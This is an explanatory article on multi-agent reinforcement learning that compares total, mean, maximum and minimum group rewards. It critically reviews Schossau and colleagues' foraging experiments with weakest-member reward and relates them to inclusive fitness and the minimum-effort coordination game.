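# Rewarding agents for the success of their group's weakest member in multi-agent reinforcement learning

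## How a group of learning agents can be paid, and ways to favour the weakest

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Their designer must decide whose success determines each program's reward. Usually it is the program's own success or that of the whole group. Less commonly, designers tie the reward to the success of whichever member is doing worst, hoping to spread results more fairly and sometimes to improve them for the whole group.

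Each program is an agent. At every step it observes the state of the environment, meaning the situation as it stands (where the food lies in a simulated room, say, and where the other agents are), and takes an action, such as moving one square. The environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome was for the task. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy so as to increase the return, which is the total reward over an episode, one run of the task from start to finish. The return matters more than any single reward because a move that earns nothing now may lead to food later. Researchers often discount later rewards:

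return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps later counts as 0.81.

A single agent usually learns in an environment whose rules stay fixed. In a group, the result of an agent's action also depends on what the others do in the same step, and the others are learning too. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. If agent A always plays rock, agent B should learn to play paper. Once A's policy changes, paper is no longer the right answer, even though the rules of the game are the same. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this dependence as a formula. The probability that agent i's action leads to a given next state is a sum over every combination of the other agents' actions. Each term is the probability of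 reaching that state under the combination, multiplied by the probability that the others' policies produce it. Retraining one of the others therefore changes the sum. Programmers often treat the other agents as part of the environment and apply single-agent methods unaltered, but Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this is correct only while the others' policies are frozen.

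### Individual reward, shared reward and social dilemmas

Agents can receive individual rewards, each for what it earned itself, or a shared reward, which is the same for every agent and computed from the whole group's results. The choice can change behaviour even in a simple task. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents that gather resources and lose a little reward at every step. With a shared reward, the best plan is to divide the field and finish quickly, but with individual rewards, an agent may do better by first taking the resources nearest its partner, even if the group then takes longer.

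Shared reward has its own drawback, which is that it is hard to work out which agent's actions produced the reward. This is called the credit assignment problem. Suppose agent A sees a resource and walks away from it just as agent B collects another one. The shared reward goes up, and A's learning algorithm may strengthen the habit of walking away. As the number of agents grows, each agent's contribution becomes a smaller part of the shared reward and is harder to detect.

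Designers accept this drawback mainly because of social dilemmas, situations in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if none cooperates. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game. Garrido-Merchán uses a version in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two self-interested players get 1 each instead of the 3 they could have had.

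No single move amounts to cooperating in a simulated world, so *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) defines cooperation and defection as properties of whole policies, separated by a threshold on some measure of behaviour, such as aggressiveness. In *SocialJax* (2025), Guo, Shi and colleagues built nine environments with dilemmas of this sort. In one, Clean Up, agents earn reward by collecting apples, which grow only while somebody keeps a nearby river clean. In another, Harvest: Open, apples grow back only where other apples remain, so an agent that takes the last one in a patch destroys the patch for everybody.

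In both environments, agents trained on individual reward did much worse than agents that all shared a common reward. The average return was 67 under individual reward and 420 under common reward in Harvest: Open, and 0 and 970 in Clean Up. The dilemma is not limited to agents trained from scratch. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) assigned agents run by the language model GPT-6-Luna to be cooperators or defectors, rewarded each one individually, and found the conditions for a social dilemma in both of its environments.

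Guo and colleagues also tried partial sharing, in which each agent's reward counted a co-player's reward at a fraction of its own. In Clean Up, the return reached 1,780 when that fraction was one half, compared with 970 under the fully shared reward. They took this as a sign that some individual incentive eases credit assignment. A bad result under a shared reward therefore does not by itself show that the group had the wrong goal, because the agents may only have struggled to learn from the signal.

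### Four shared rewards on one set of scores

A designer who opts for a shared reward still has to choose the number. Let an agent's score be what it achieved itself, for instance the food it collected, and write the scores of n agents as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Four simple choices are:

- total reward: x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- mean reward: (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n
- maximum reward: max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- minimum reward: min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

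The total and the mean differ only in scale when the group's size is fixed. In economic research on human teams, List and Shah (2022), in *The Impact of Team Incentives on Performance in Graduate School*, call pay tied to the most productive member "Best Shot" and pay tied to the least productive member "Weakest Link".

In a group of four agents with scores of 10, 8, 6 and 2, the strongest could either collect one more unit or give one of its units to the weakest.

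| Event | Scores | Total | Mean | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 8, 6, 2 | 26 | 6.5 | 10 | 2 |
| The strongest collects one more unit | 11, 8, 6, 2 | 27 | 6.75 | 11 | 2 |
| The strongest gives one unit to the weakest | 9, 8, 6, 3 | 26 | 6.5 | 9 | 3 |

Under total or mean reward, the extra unit raises every agent's reward and the gift has no effect. Under maximum reward, the gift lowers every agent's reward by one unit. Under minimum reward, the gift raises every agent's reward and the extra unit has no effect.

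The minimum reward still depends partly on the group total, because the lowest score can never exceed the mean. If four agents share 26 units, the minimum can be at most 6.5, and they have to collect more to raise it further. Below that limit, though, three of the four agents can collect more without changing their reward, which makes the minimum a sparse signal to learn from.

The four rewards also turn the prisoner's dilemma into different games. If both players receive the total, each does better by cooperating whatever the other does. If both receive the maximum, the best outcome is for one to exploit the other, because both then receive 5. If both receive the minimum, exploiting a cooperator no longer helps, because both then receive the victim's 0. But a player whose partner defects now gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so two players can get stuck defecting, a weakness that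 the minimum-effort game shows more fully.

The best way to combine agents' results into a group reward depends on what the group is for. *s³* (2026), a method for training teams of language models on problems with a correct final answer, uses the maximum: the team succeeds if at least one agent gets the answer right, minus a penalty for the amount of text the team generated. A sum would reward a team simply for being larger, and an average would encourage the agents to solve the problem separately and then argue towards a consensus. This reasoning is sound when one right answer is enough, but it fails when each agent's result matters in its own right, such as when the agents represent different people or have to survive on what they collect.

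### Three ways to favour the weakest

The most direct way to favour the weakest agent is to reward every agent with the lowest score in the group. An agent's own score then affects its reward only when it is the lowest. *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member* (Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze, 2025) compared this scheme with mean and maximum reward in groups of four foraging agents.

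A designer can instead leave each agent its own reward and add a bonus for raising the minimum. Adding an extra reward to steer learning goes by the name of reward shaping. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, write the shaped reward as r + F, where r comes from the task and F depends on the lowest well-being in the group before and after a step:

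- F = ξ if the lowest well-being rises
- F = 0 if it stays the same
- F = −ξ if it falls

In the example, the gift raises the lowest score from 2 to 3, and the giver receives a bonus of ξ. The giver gains overall only if ξ exceeds what the unit was worth to it. The formula gives the same bonus for a rise from 2 to 3 as for a rise from 2 to 6, so it rewards frequent small improvements at least as much as one large improvement.

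The gentlest option keeps every score in the reward but gives the lower ones more weight. Schossau and colleagues name the harmonic mean as one candidate but do not test it. It is the number of agents divided by the sum of 1/x over their scores. For scores of 10, 8, 6 and 2, it is about 4.49, between the minimum of 2 and the ordinary mean of 6.5. If the strongest agent collects one more unit, the harmonic mean rises only to 4.53, but if it instead gives one of its 10 units to the weakest, the mean rises to 5.43. The gift therefore raises the mean about twenty times as much. Mixing a flat fraction of the co-players' rewards into an agent's own, as in the Clean Up experiment, does not favour the weakest in this sense, since a unit counts the same whichever co-player collects it.

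None of these designs requires agents to care about one another. An agent that gives away food because its reward depends on the weakest member's success is still maximising its own reward, so its generosity is not evidence that it cares about the others.

### Maximin and its source

The minimum reward applies maximin, the principle of making the worst-off party as well off as possible. Woodgate and colleagues take it from a 1958 work by the philosopher John Rawls. His best-known version, the difference principle, permits social and economic inequalities only if they work "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*). In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) distinguished this standard of fair distribution from the maximin rule for choosing under uncertainty,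 by which a decision-maker prepares for the worst case.

The minimum reward only loosely follows Rawls's principle. Rawls was judging the economic institutions of a society that already secures equal liberties and fair opportunity, and by the least advantaged he meant a class of people who do their share of the work. A minimum reward favours an agent that scores 2 even if it does so because it has learned to stand still. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that the principle itself leads to absurd decisions. The four foragers are a possible example, since the minimum reward ranks scores of 3, 3, 3 and 3 above 10, 8, 6 and 2, although the group's total falls from 26 units to 12.

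### Measuring inequality

The minimum describes one agent. To describe the whole distribution, researchers often use the Gini index, which runs from 0, when all scores are equal, towards 1, when one agent has everything. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) computes it from agents' rewards as

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

For 10, 8, 6 and 2, the gaps between the six pairs of agents are 2, 4, 8, 2, 6 and 4, which add up to 26. The double sum counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 52. The denominator is 2 × 4 × 26 = 208, and the index is 0.25. The index rises to about 0.27 if the strongest agent gains one unit, and falls to about 0.19 if that agent instead gives one unit to the weakest. In a group of four, the index cannot exceed 0.75, which it reaches when one agent holds everything.

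Schossau and colleagues use a measure they call the despotic index. They rank the agents from highest score to lowest, plot the scores in that order, and take the steepness of the line. They give no rule for fitting the line, but an ordinary least-squares fit to the four scores falls by 2.6 units per rank. The slope is 2.9 after the extra unit and 2.0 after the gift. The Gini index changes in the same direction in both cases, but if all four agents double their scores, it stays at 0.25 while the slope doubles to 5.2. A steeper line may therefore only mean that the group collected more.

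Neither index measures how much there is to share. Four agents with 2 units each score a perfect 0 on both, though the weakest is no better off than before and the others have lost 18 units between them. The group total has the opposite fault, since it ignores how the units are shared. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation* reports runs of the Harvest game in which one agent never learned to collect apples, and the total was very high because one fewer agent was stripping the trees. One remedy in that paper is to multiply the total by 1 minus the Gini index. For the four scores, this gives 19.5 at the start, 19.75 after the extra unit and 21 after the gift.

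### Three questions for every case

A combined figure of that kind does not show which agents gained and which lost, so it is better to ask separately whether the group total rises, whether the weakest member gains, and whether any agent ends up with less than it would have had under another reward.

Training on minimum reward can improve a group's overall results and still leave some agents worse off. For example, suppose training on mean reward produces scores of 10, 8, 6 and 2, while training on minimum reward produces 7, 7, 7 and 7. The total rises from 26 to 28, the lowest score rises by 5 and inequality disappears, but two of the four agents score lower. Whether that counts against the minimum reward depends on one's values, but a study that reports only totals and inequality indexes does not show the loss.

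Loss here means a loss of score, which is separate from the training reward. An agent that collects 10 units in a group whose minimum is 2 receives a reward of 2 during training, but it still has the 10 units. If the agents are interchangeable, it is reasonable to compare the top-ranked agent under one reward with the top-ranked agent under another. But if they differ in ability or position, as when one can reach food that another cannot, the comparison has to be between the same agent's scores under each training scheme.

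## Foraging agents paid by their weakest member

Schossau and colleagues tested minimum reward on groups of four agents that gathered food in a simulated room, using agents that evolved over thousands of generations in one experiment and agents that learned by trial and error in another. In both, the best groups under minimum reward divided their food more evenly than the best groups under mean reward, and the amounts they collected did not differ significantly. The study first appeared as a preprint, *Incentivising cooperation by rewarding the weakest member* (2022), and then as a journal article in July 2025 with a second task added. In the article's abstract, the researchers also make the stronger claim that the agents did better individually than purely selfish ones, but the article describes no experiment with selfish agents.

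### The evolution experiment

The room measured 16 × 16 tiles, and one agent started in each corner. A run lasted 100 steps. At each step an agent could move forward, turn left or right, hand over food or do nothing, and it could also send a beep across the room. An agent collected food by moving onto it, and handed food over by putting it on the tile in front or giving it to another agent standing there. Each agent sensed how much food it held, what lay directly ahead and the other agents' beeps.

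The agents did not have to learn anything during a run. Each had a policy in the form of a Markov Brain, a small network of logic gates and mathematical operations, with nine internal nodes that could store information from one step to the next. A genome specified the gates and the connections between them. Better policies came from selection among genomes, by a procedure known as an evolutionary or genetic algorithm:

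1. Create 100 agents with random genomes.
2. Let the agents forage in groups of four, and count the food each one holds at the end of the run.
3. Compute the group's mean, minimum or maximum, and use it as the agent's fitness.
4. Choose parents for the next generation at random, with chances proportional to fitness. If the fitness values of the whole population add up to 500, an agent with a fitness of 10 has a 2% chance at each draw.
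5. Copy the parents' genomes with occasional mutations, which alter single points, delete genes or duplicate them.
6. Repeat from step 2 for 50,000 generations.

The researchers formed groups in two ways. In clonal groups, an agent foraged with three copies of itself. The researchers removed the copies afterwards, so the group's result counted for only one genome. In random groups, four members of the population foraged together and all received the same fitness. The three rewards and two kinds of group gave six conditions, and the researchers ran each one 40 times.

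Whether an agent is grouped with its clones or with random companions should matter most under minimum reward. Suppose that in an early generation one agent in ten can collect food and the rest collect nothing. A capable agent grouped with its clones always gets a positive score. With random companions, ignoring gifts, it gets one only if all three of the others can also forage, which happens about once in a thousand runs. In the other runs its fitness is 0, the same as that of an agent that stands still. Random grouping hurts a capable agent less under mean reward, because the agent raises the average of any group it joins.

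### The Q-learning experiment

In the second experiment, the agents did learn from reward. The grid was smaller, at 8 × 8 tiles, and a run lasted 50 steps. Every agent could see the whole grid and moved north, south, east or west. Whenever an agent tried to move onto a tile occupied by another agent, it gave that agent one unit of food. Agents had no separate action for giving.

Q-learning works with a table of estimates. For each state of the grid and each possible action, the table holds a number, Q, that estimates the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts well afterwards. At the start the estimates are arbitrary. After each step the algorithm corrects the entry for the action just taken:

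new Q = 0.2 × old Q + 0.8 × (reward + γ × highest Q in the next state)

The term in brackets is a new estimate of the entry's value. It adds the reward the agent just received to the most it can expect from its new position, with later reward discounted by the factor γ. Schossau and colleagues set the learning rate to 0.8, so each update replaces most of the old value. For example, if an entry is 2, the reward is 1, the best next entry is 3 and γ is 0.9, the new estimate is 3.7 and the entry changes to 3.36. Over many updates, the value of food several moves away reaches the entries for the moves that lead to it.

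The agents began by acting entirely at random, because an agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would never find out whether another was better. The share of random actions shrank as training went on. The researchers also stored up to 50,000 past steps and trained the tables on random samples of 2,000, a technique called experience replay. Training lasted 10,000 runs, and the policies stopped improving after about 5,000 on average.

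As in the evolution experiment, there were two kinds of group. Under centralised control, one table covered the joint moves of all four agents. Each agent had four possible moves, which gave 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 joint moves, so the table held 256 estimates per state. Under decentralised control, each agent had its own table with four estimates per state, and all four agents received the same reward.

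Neither kind of table could be complete. If each of the 64 tiles can be empty or hold food, another agent or the agent itself, there are 4⁶⁴ possible states, about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers stored only states that came up in training and deleted those that had gone unused for 2,000 runs. They argued that this did little harm because agents would soon relearn that a forgotten bad state was unrewarding, since moving onto food brings a reward and moving onto an empty tile does not. This description fits mean reward, but under minimum reward an agent that eats usually sees no change in its reward unless it is the weakest, so deleting entries may have harmed these agents more.

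The article is also unclear about when the agents received the reward. In one passage the reward comes at the end of the run, but in another the researchers record rewards after every step. If rewards came at every step, the minimum could be taken over the food collected in that step or over the running totals. A minimum over each step's food would favour agents that eat at the same moment, while a minimum over running totals would favour helping whoever has fallen behind. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to check the code to find out which method was used.

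### Group totals

In the evolution experiment, clonal groups under mean and minimum reward collected the most food. The results for all six conditions were as follows.

| Group | Reward | Group total | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Minimum | Joint highest | Nearly equal |
| Clones | Mean | Joint highest | Steeper than under minimum reward |
| Clones | Maximum | Lower | Very steep, with one agent far ahead |
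| Random members | Minimum | Lower | Flatter than under mean or maximum reward, steeper than for clones |
| Random members | Mean | Lower | Steeper than for clones |
| Random members | Maximum | Lower | Very steep, with one agent far ahead |

Schossau and colleagues show the totals only as bar charts, without giving the numbers. In the preprint, the scale for group totals ends at 150 units in the evolution experiment and at 50 in the Q-learning experiment. All four conditions marked "lower" differed significantly from both leading conditions.

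The Q-learning results followed the same pattern. Centrally controlled groups collected more food than groups with separate policies under all three rewards. Among the centrally controlled groups, those trained on the mean or minimum reward did better than those trained on the maximum reward, again with no significant difference between mean and minimum.

That finding is weaker than it may seem. The researchers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two sets of results by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. For example, if 70% of runs in one condition and 40% in the other fell below 100 units, the gap there would be 30 percentage points. Because the researchers made ten comparisons, they set a strict significance threshold of 0.001. With 40 runs in each condition, the gap has to reach about 44 percentage points to pass. If both sets of results were bell-shaped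 with equal spread, their averages would have to differ by more than one standard deviation. Minimum reward could therefore have modestly reduced or increased the group's food without the test detecting it.

Schossau and colleagues also write that minimum reward "leads to optimal performance", but their comparison shows only that it performed best of six conditions. If every free tile of the larger room held one unit of food, there were 252 units to collect, or 63 in each agent's quarter. An agent would need about 77 steps, including turns, to sweep its own quarter row by row, so a well-organised group could have collected all the food with time to spare. The best groups evidently fell well short of that.

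The same arithmetic helps explain why the agents could share food equally with little or no loss in the total. The four agents started in equivalent positions with equal amounts of food around them, so the plan that collected the most food also gave everyone the same share. Minimum reward and mean reward therefore favoured the same plan. If one agent had been slower or had started in a corner without food, the group would have had to spend steps carrying food to it, and the total would probably have fallen.

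### Why separate policies did worse

Centralised control did better even though its single table had to learn 256 estimates for each state, compared with 16 for the four separate tables together. The single table had a more consistent signal to learn from, because the same joint move in the same state leads to the same result, whereas the result of one agent's move also depends on what the other three do.

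Experience replay makes this worse. The replay store holds 50,000 steps, or the last 1,000 runs of 50 steps each, so an agent with its own table trained partly on situations in which its companions still followed older policies. Minimum reward makes learning separately harder still, because an agent's extra effort is wasted if another agent stays behind.

OpenAI dealt with a similar problem when it trained a team to play the video game Dota 2. It used a setting called "team spirit", which controlled the balance between individual skill and team strategy and changed during training. Schossau and colleagues object that somebody has to adapt this schedule to each new problem, and that training may fail if the schedule is wrong. Minimum reward has no such setting, but it also gives agents no early period in which to learn from their own successes. Schossau and colleagues' results with separate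 policies suggest that a group of independent learners could benefit from such a period.

### Who gained and who lost

Minimum reward gave the flattest distribution in both experiments. The researchers sorted the agents by catch within each run before averaging, so the line would have been steep even if a different agent had dominated each run. Sorting creates some slope even among equally skilled agents, because it always puts the luckiest first. A nearly flat line therefore means that the four agents ended almost every run with similar amounts.

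Maximum reward had the opposite effect. In *Incentivising cooperation by rewarding the weakest member*, the chart of individual catches in the evolution experiment runs to 60 units for mean and minimum reward, and to 120 for maximum reward. Schossau and colleagues suggest that the other agents may have kept out of the leader's way or handed it their food, but did not establish which.

The same uncertainty applies to minimum reward, because the researchers counted what each agent held at the end, after any gifts. Four equal holdings could mean all four agents gathered equally, or that two did most of the gathering and gave away their surplus. Final holdings are evidence only about the distribution of reward, though the article describes the outcome as a fair distribution of both labour and reward.

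If a clonal group collects the same total under mean and minimum reward, the flatter distribution under minimum reward means that the top-ranked agents collect less and the bottom-ranked agents collect more by the same amount. The four agents were interchangeable, so each was equally likely to end up at any rank and collected, on average, a quarter of the total under either reward.

Schossau and colleagues nevertheless conclude that minimum reward "increases individual rewards". It did so for the weakest agent in the best groups, and for the average agent compared with maximum reward, but the strongest agent did better under mean reward and far better under maximum reward.

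The article does not make clear how the weakest agent fared with random groups and separate policies. These groups collected less food, which by itself lowers the despotic index, so the line may be flatter only because the strongest agents lost more than the weakest did.

This complicates the statement in the Q-learning results that "decentralized (group-level)" control led to flatter hierarchies under all three rewards. By the article's definitions, group-level control is centralised, so one of the two terms must be wrong. The wrong term is probably "decentralized", because clonal groups, the counterpart of centralised control in the evolution experiment, had the flatter distributions under mean and minimum reward. If so, centralised control led to both more food and a more equal division of it. If "group-level" is the wrong term, separate policies led to a more equal division, but perhaps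 only because there was less food to divide.

### The comparison with selfish agents

In the abstract of the version that the journal accepted on 8 July 2025, Schossau and colleagues wrote that minimum reward yields more equitable behaviour "while also maximizing individual outcomes". They made no claim about selfish agents in that version. In the abstract published on 25 July, they wrote that equitably minded agents achieve "higher individual outcomes than agents pursuing purely selfish strategies".

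To test this, the researchers would have needed a condition in which each agent's fitness or reward was the food that agent held. The main text describes only mean, minimum and maximum reward, and refers to "the same reward schemes" for the second task. None of these schemes is selfish, even with random groups or separate policies, because every member still receives the group's score.

Selfish agents may not have done badly. Individual reward led to very poor results in Harvest and Clean Up, which contain a social dilemma, but Schossau and colleagues describe no such dilemma in their foraging room and say the task requires no explicit cooperation. A selfish agent that starts in a corner full of food has good reason to eat what is nearest, which is also what the group needs it to do. Individual reward would also avoid the credit assignment problem. The article's introduction cites an argument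 that individual rewards work better than shared ones in large groups.

Conflict is more likely on the smaller grid, which has at most 60 units of food for 200 moves. Agents will run out of food near them and compete for the rest. Selfish agents might then waste moves on the same targets or end up with unequal shares. An experiment to measure how much they would lose would be easy to run with the existing code. Without it, the study supports a comparison of three shared rewards but doesn't show whether sharing was needed.

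### The intersection task

Schossau and colleagues used a second task, which is not in the preprint, to test whether their results depended on foraging. Agents crossed an intersection, and each agent's reward depended on how quickly it reached a goal. This reward came late and rarely, unlike food, which an agent can pick up at almost every step. They report that minimum reward again gave a flatter distribution and better group performance, especially under group-level selection, and conclude that its benefits "may apply more broadly to cooperative tasks".

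An intersection is a useful addition because agents can block one another there. Suppose four vehicles would arrive after 4, 6, 8 and 14 steps, and the first could wait three steps to let the last one through. If the last vehicle then arrives after 10 steps and the other two are not delayed, the arrival times become 7, 6, 8 and 10. Under minimum reward, every agent benefits, because the slowest takes 10 steps instead of 14. Waiting also raises the mean reward, since the total falls from 32 steps to 31. If waiting saved the last vehicle only two steps, the total would rise to 33, so waiting would lower the mean reward but still raise the minimum reward. Whether minimum reward improves the flow of traffic therefore depends on how often vehicles can help the slowest one without delaying the rest much.

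The main text reports the result in one paragraph without figures and does not specify which other reward led to worse group performance. In the foraging task, minimum reward beat maximum reward and tied with mean reward. Beating mean reward at the intersection would be a stronger result than any in the main experiments. As reported, the intersection task makes it less likely that the flat distribution is peculiar to foraging, but it adds little evidence about efficiency.

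### Group-level selection and inclusive fitness

Schossau and colleagues took the two kinds of group from biology. Natural selection ordinarily favours organisms that leave more offspring than their neighbours, which makes it hard to explain why some organisms help others when doing so reduces their own chances of reproducing. One proposed explanation is group-level selection, in which traits that help the group can spread if groups compete and the members of a group reproduce or fail together, as the cells of a body do. Another is inclusive fitness, the idea proposed by the biologist William Hamilton in 1964 that an organism's genetic success includes its effect on relatives, who carry some of the same genes.

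The paper uses clonal groups and centralised control to represent group-level selection, and random groups and separate policies to represent inclusive fitness. It acknowledges that the match is loose, because Q-learning policies do not reproduce and so nothing is selected in the biological sense, and it calls the exact degree of similarity "open for debate". It defines inclusive fitness broadly, as a situation in which one agent's performance depends on another's, and sets aside kin selection, which concerns help between relatives, as hard to transfer to reinforcement learning.

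Clones are the closest relatives possible, so a clonal group is as good an example of help between relatives as of group-level selection. The random groups may also have been less genetically varied than the word "random" implies. In a population of only 100 that reproduces by copying, all members usually descend from one ancestor a few hundred generations earlier. After 50,000 generations, four random members were probably close cousins, so the poorer results of random groups come from a fairly mild departure from cloning.

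Schossau and colleagues point out that group-level selection in nature often produces a division of labour with very unequal rewards, so the analogy does not explain equality either. A queen bee leaves thousands of offspring, for example, while most workers leave none. Clonal groups developed a similar hierarchy under maximum reward, even though all four members had the same genome. Group-level selection made the agents good at raising the group's score, and the choice of score determined whether one agent or all four got the food.

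Wang, Hughes and colleagues combined multi-agent reinforcement learning with a structured form of natural selection to study social dilemmas that unfold over time. Each agent learned its own policy, but all of them shared an evolved network that produced part of their reward. Schossau and colleagues studied selection and learning in separate experiments, using a reward that the designer had fixed in advance.

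### Weighting rewards by genetic similarity

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) translate inclusive fitness more literally in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*. They had presented the idea in a 2022 workshop paper, *Inclusive Rewards as a First Step Towards Evolutionary Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. Each agent has a genotype, a short list of numbers, and the similarity h of two agents is the share of positions at which their lists agree. For example, the lists 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 0 agree at three of four positions, so h is 0.75. An agent's reward is its own payoff plus every other agent's payoff, each multiplied by that agent's h with the first.

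That is enough to resolve Garrido-Merchán's version of the prisoner's dilemma. Against a cooperator, cooperating is now worth 3 + 0.75 × 3 = 5.25, and defecting is worth 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0.75 × 5 = 3.75, and defecting is worth 1.75. Cooperating is better in both cases. More generally, if helping reduces the helper's reward by c and increases the other agent's by b, it is worthwhile when h × b is greater than c. This is Hamilton's rule, with h in place of biological relatedness.

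Rosseau and colleagues tested the reward with 64 agents, one for each combination of six genes with two variants each. The agents used Q-learning and could recognise individual opponents but not see their genes. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them exceeded c/b and to defect against the rest, as Hamilton's rule predicts. All the agents defected when each received only its own payoff, a selfish baseline that the foraging study lacks.

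In another experiment, the agents could not tell opponents apart, so they had to treat them all alike. They lived in eight communities of eight genetically identical agents, with some links between communities. Cooperation was more common when helping gave the recipient much more than the helper lost, and when most links stayed within a community, so that agents mainly met their own kind. Some cooperation appeared even without the inclusive reward.

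Similarity-weighted reward can sustain cooperation, but like a flat share of the co-players' rewards, it does not favour the weakest member. An agent that gives away one unit loses 1 and gains h, its genetic similarity to the recipient. Because h is never more than 1, a simple transfer cannot increase the agent's reward. Under minimum reward, the same transfer increases the agent's reward whenever it raises the lowest score. Similarity weighting also gives an agent no reason to help when h is 0, while minimum reward leads agents to help the weakest member whatever its genes.

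### Larger and mixed groups

All the foraging groups had four members. The arrangement that worked best, a single table for the whole group, would be harder to use with more agents because each one multiplies the number of joint moves by four, giving 65,536 for eight agents and nearly 17 million for twelve. The table would be too large to use, so a designer would need a neural network or separate policies, which did worse. Schossau and colleagues expect their results to "easily generalize" to deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, arguing that only the way of storing estimates changes, but they did not test this. A network also has to learn which features of a state matter, and a reward that seldom depends on an agent's own actions provides little information for learning this.

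Evolution with clones avoids the problem of joint moves because all the copies share one genome. But it assumes that the designer supplies every member of the group. The authors leave open how minimum reward would work among agents with different policies, "especially selfish ones", and suggest trying it in groups that include people or language models.

A selfish agent could exploit a group trained on minimum reward. The others have reason to feed whoever holds the least, regardless of why that agent holds so little. If agents can share food, the selfish one could let the others gather and accept their gifts until it held as much as they did. Training would reinforce this giving, because the others would receive a higher reward for feeding the selfish agent than for letting it go hungry.

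## The minimum-effort game: what payment by the lowest score does to incentives

The foraging agents gave up nothing by gathering food, because their reward did not penalize effort. In many other tasks, an agent that makes an effort may use up energy or give away food it could have kept. Economists study payment by the lowest score under these conditions with the minimum-effort game, or weakest-link game. *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) gives the example of airport ground crews. Each crew has its own task, and the slowest one determines when the aircraft can leave.

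All players choose an effort level at the same time, and each receives

payoff = a × lowest effort in the group − b × own effort + c

Here a is the value of raising the lowest effort by one unit, b is the cost of one unit of a player's own effort, and c is a fixed payment that keeps the result above zero. In the best-known experiment, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, let students choose efforts from 1 to 7, with a = $0.20, b = $0.10 and c = $0.60. Some of the resulting payoffs are:

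| Own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

### Why every common effort is an equilibrium

Suppose everyone chooses 4 and earns $1.00. A player who moves up to 5 pays another $0.10 and gains nothing, because the lowest effort is still 4. A player who drops to 3 saves $0.10 but loses $0.20, because the lowest effort falls to 3. Either change leaves the player with $0.90. When no player can gain by changing alone, the players are in a Nash equilibrium.

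The argument works at every effort level as long as a > b > 0. If the others stay at the same level, a player who moves up one step loses b, and a player who moves down one step loses a − b. The game therefore has seven equilibria in which all players choose the same effort, with payoffs from $0.70 each at effort 1 to $1.30 each at effort 7. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, all players want the same outcome, but they may still fail to reach it because they do not know what the others will choose.

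Under this formula, one more unit of effort always costs a player b, but it earns a only if all the others choose at least as much. The extra unit is worth its cost if the probability of that is greater than b/a, which is one half with these payoffs. In a pair, the other player has to be more likely than not to match the effort. In a group of 16, if the others choose independently, each of the 15 has to be more than 95% likely to match it.

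### The collapse in large groups

Van Huyck and colleagues ran the game with 14 to 16 students at a time, usually for ten rounds. The students could not communicate, and after each round they learned only the lowest effort. Some groups then played with the cost of effort set to zero, then with the original cost again, and finally in pairs. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, summarises what happened:

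| Players | Cost of effort (b) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole group | $0.10 | 72% reached effort 1 within ten rounds |
| Whole group | $0 | 84% chose effort 7 at once, and 96% reached it by the fifth round |
| Whole group, original cost again | $0.10 | 84% reached effort 1 within five rounds |
| Fixed pairs | $0.10 | 90% reached effort 7 within seven rounds |
| Pairs that changed every round | $0.10 | No clear trend |

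*Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) reports that in the first round of the large groups, 31% of the students chose the highest effort, 7, and only 2% chose the lowest, 1. But one low choice wastes everyone else's extra effort. In a later experiment, *Do we all coordinate in the long run* found that players above the minimum tend to move down to it, regardless of the stakes or how many rounds remain. If a few of them go below it, the minimum falls again.

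The fixed pairs succeeded even though these students had just seen their large groups collapse. In a pair, a player who chooses 7 and sees a minimum of 4 knows that the partner chose 4. By staying at 7 for a round or two, the player can show that a higher effort would be safe. In a group of 15, the other players cannot see this choice because the announced minimum does not change.

Crawford also considered what happens if strategies with higher payoffs spread through a population, as in evolution. In his two-effort version of the game, high effort yields 2 if everyone in the group chooses it and 0 otherwise, while low effort always yields 1. If players meet in random pairs, high effort spreads as long as more than half the population already chooses it. If the whole population plays as one group, a single low choice reduces the payoff from high effort to 0, so low effort spreads.

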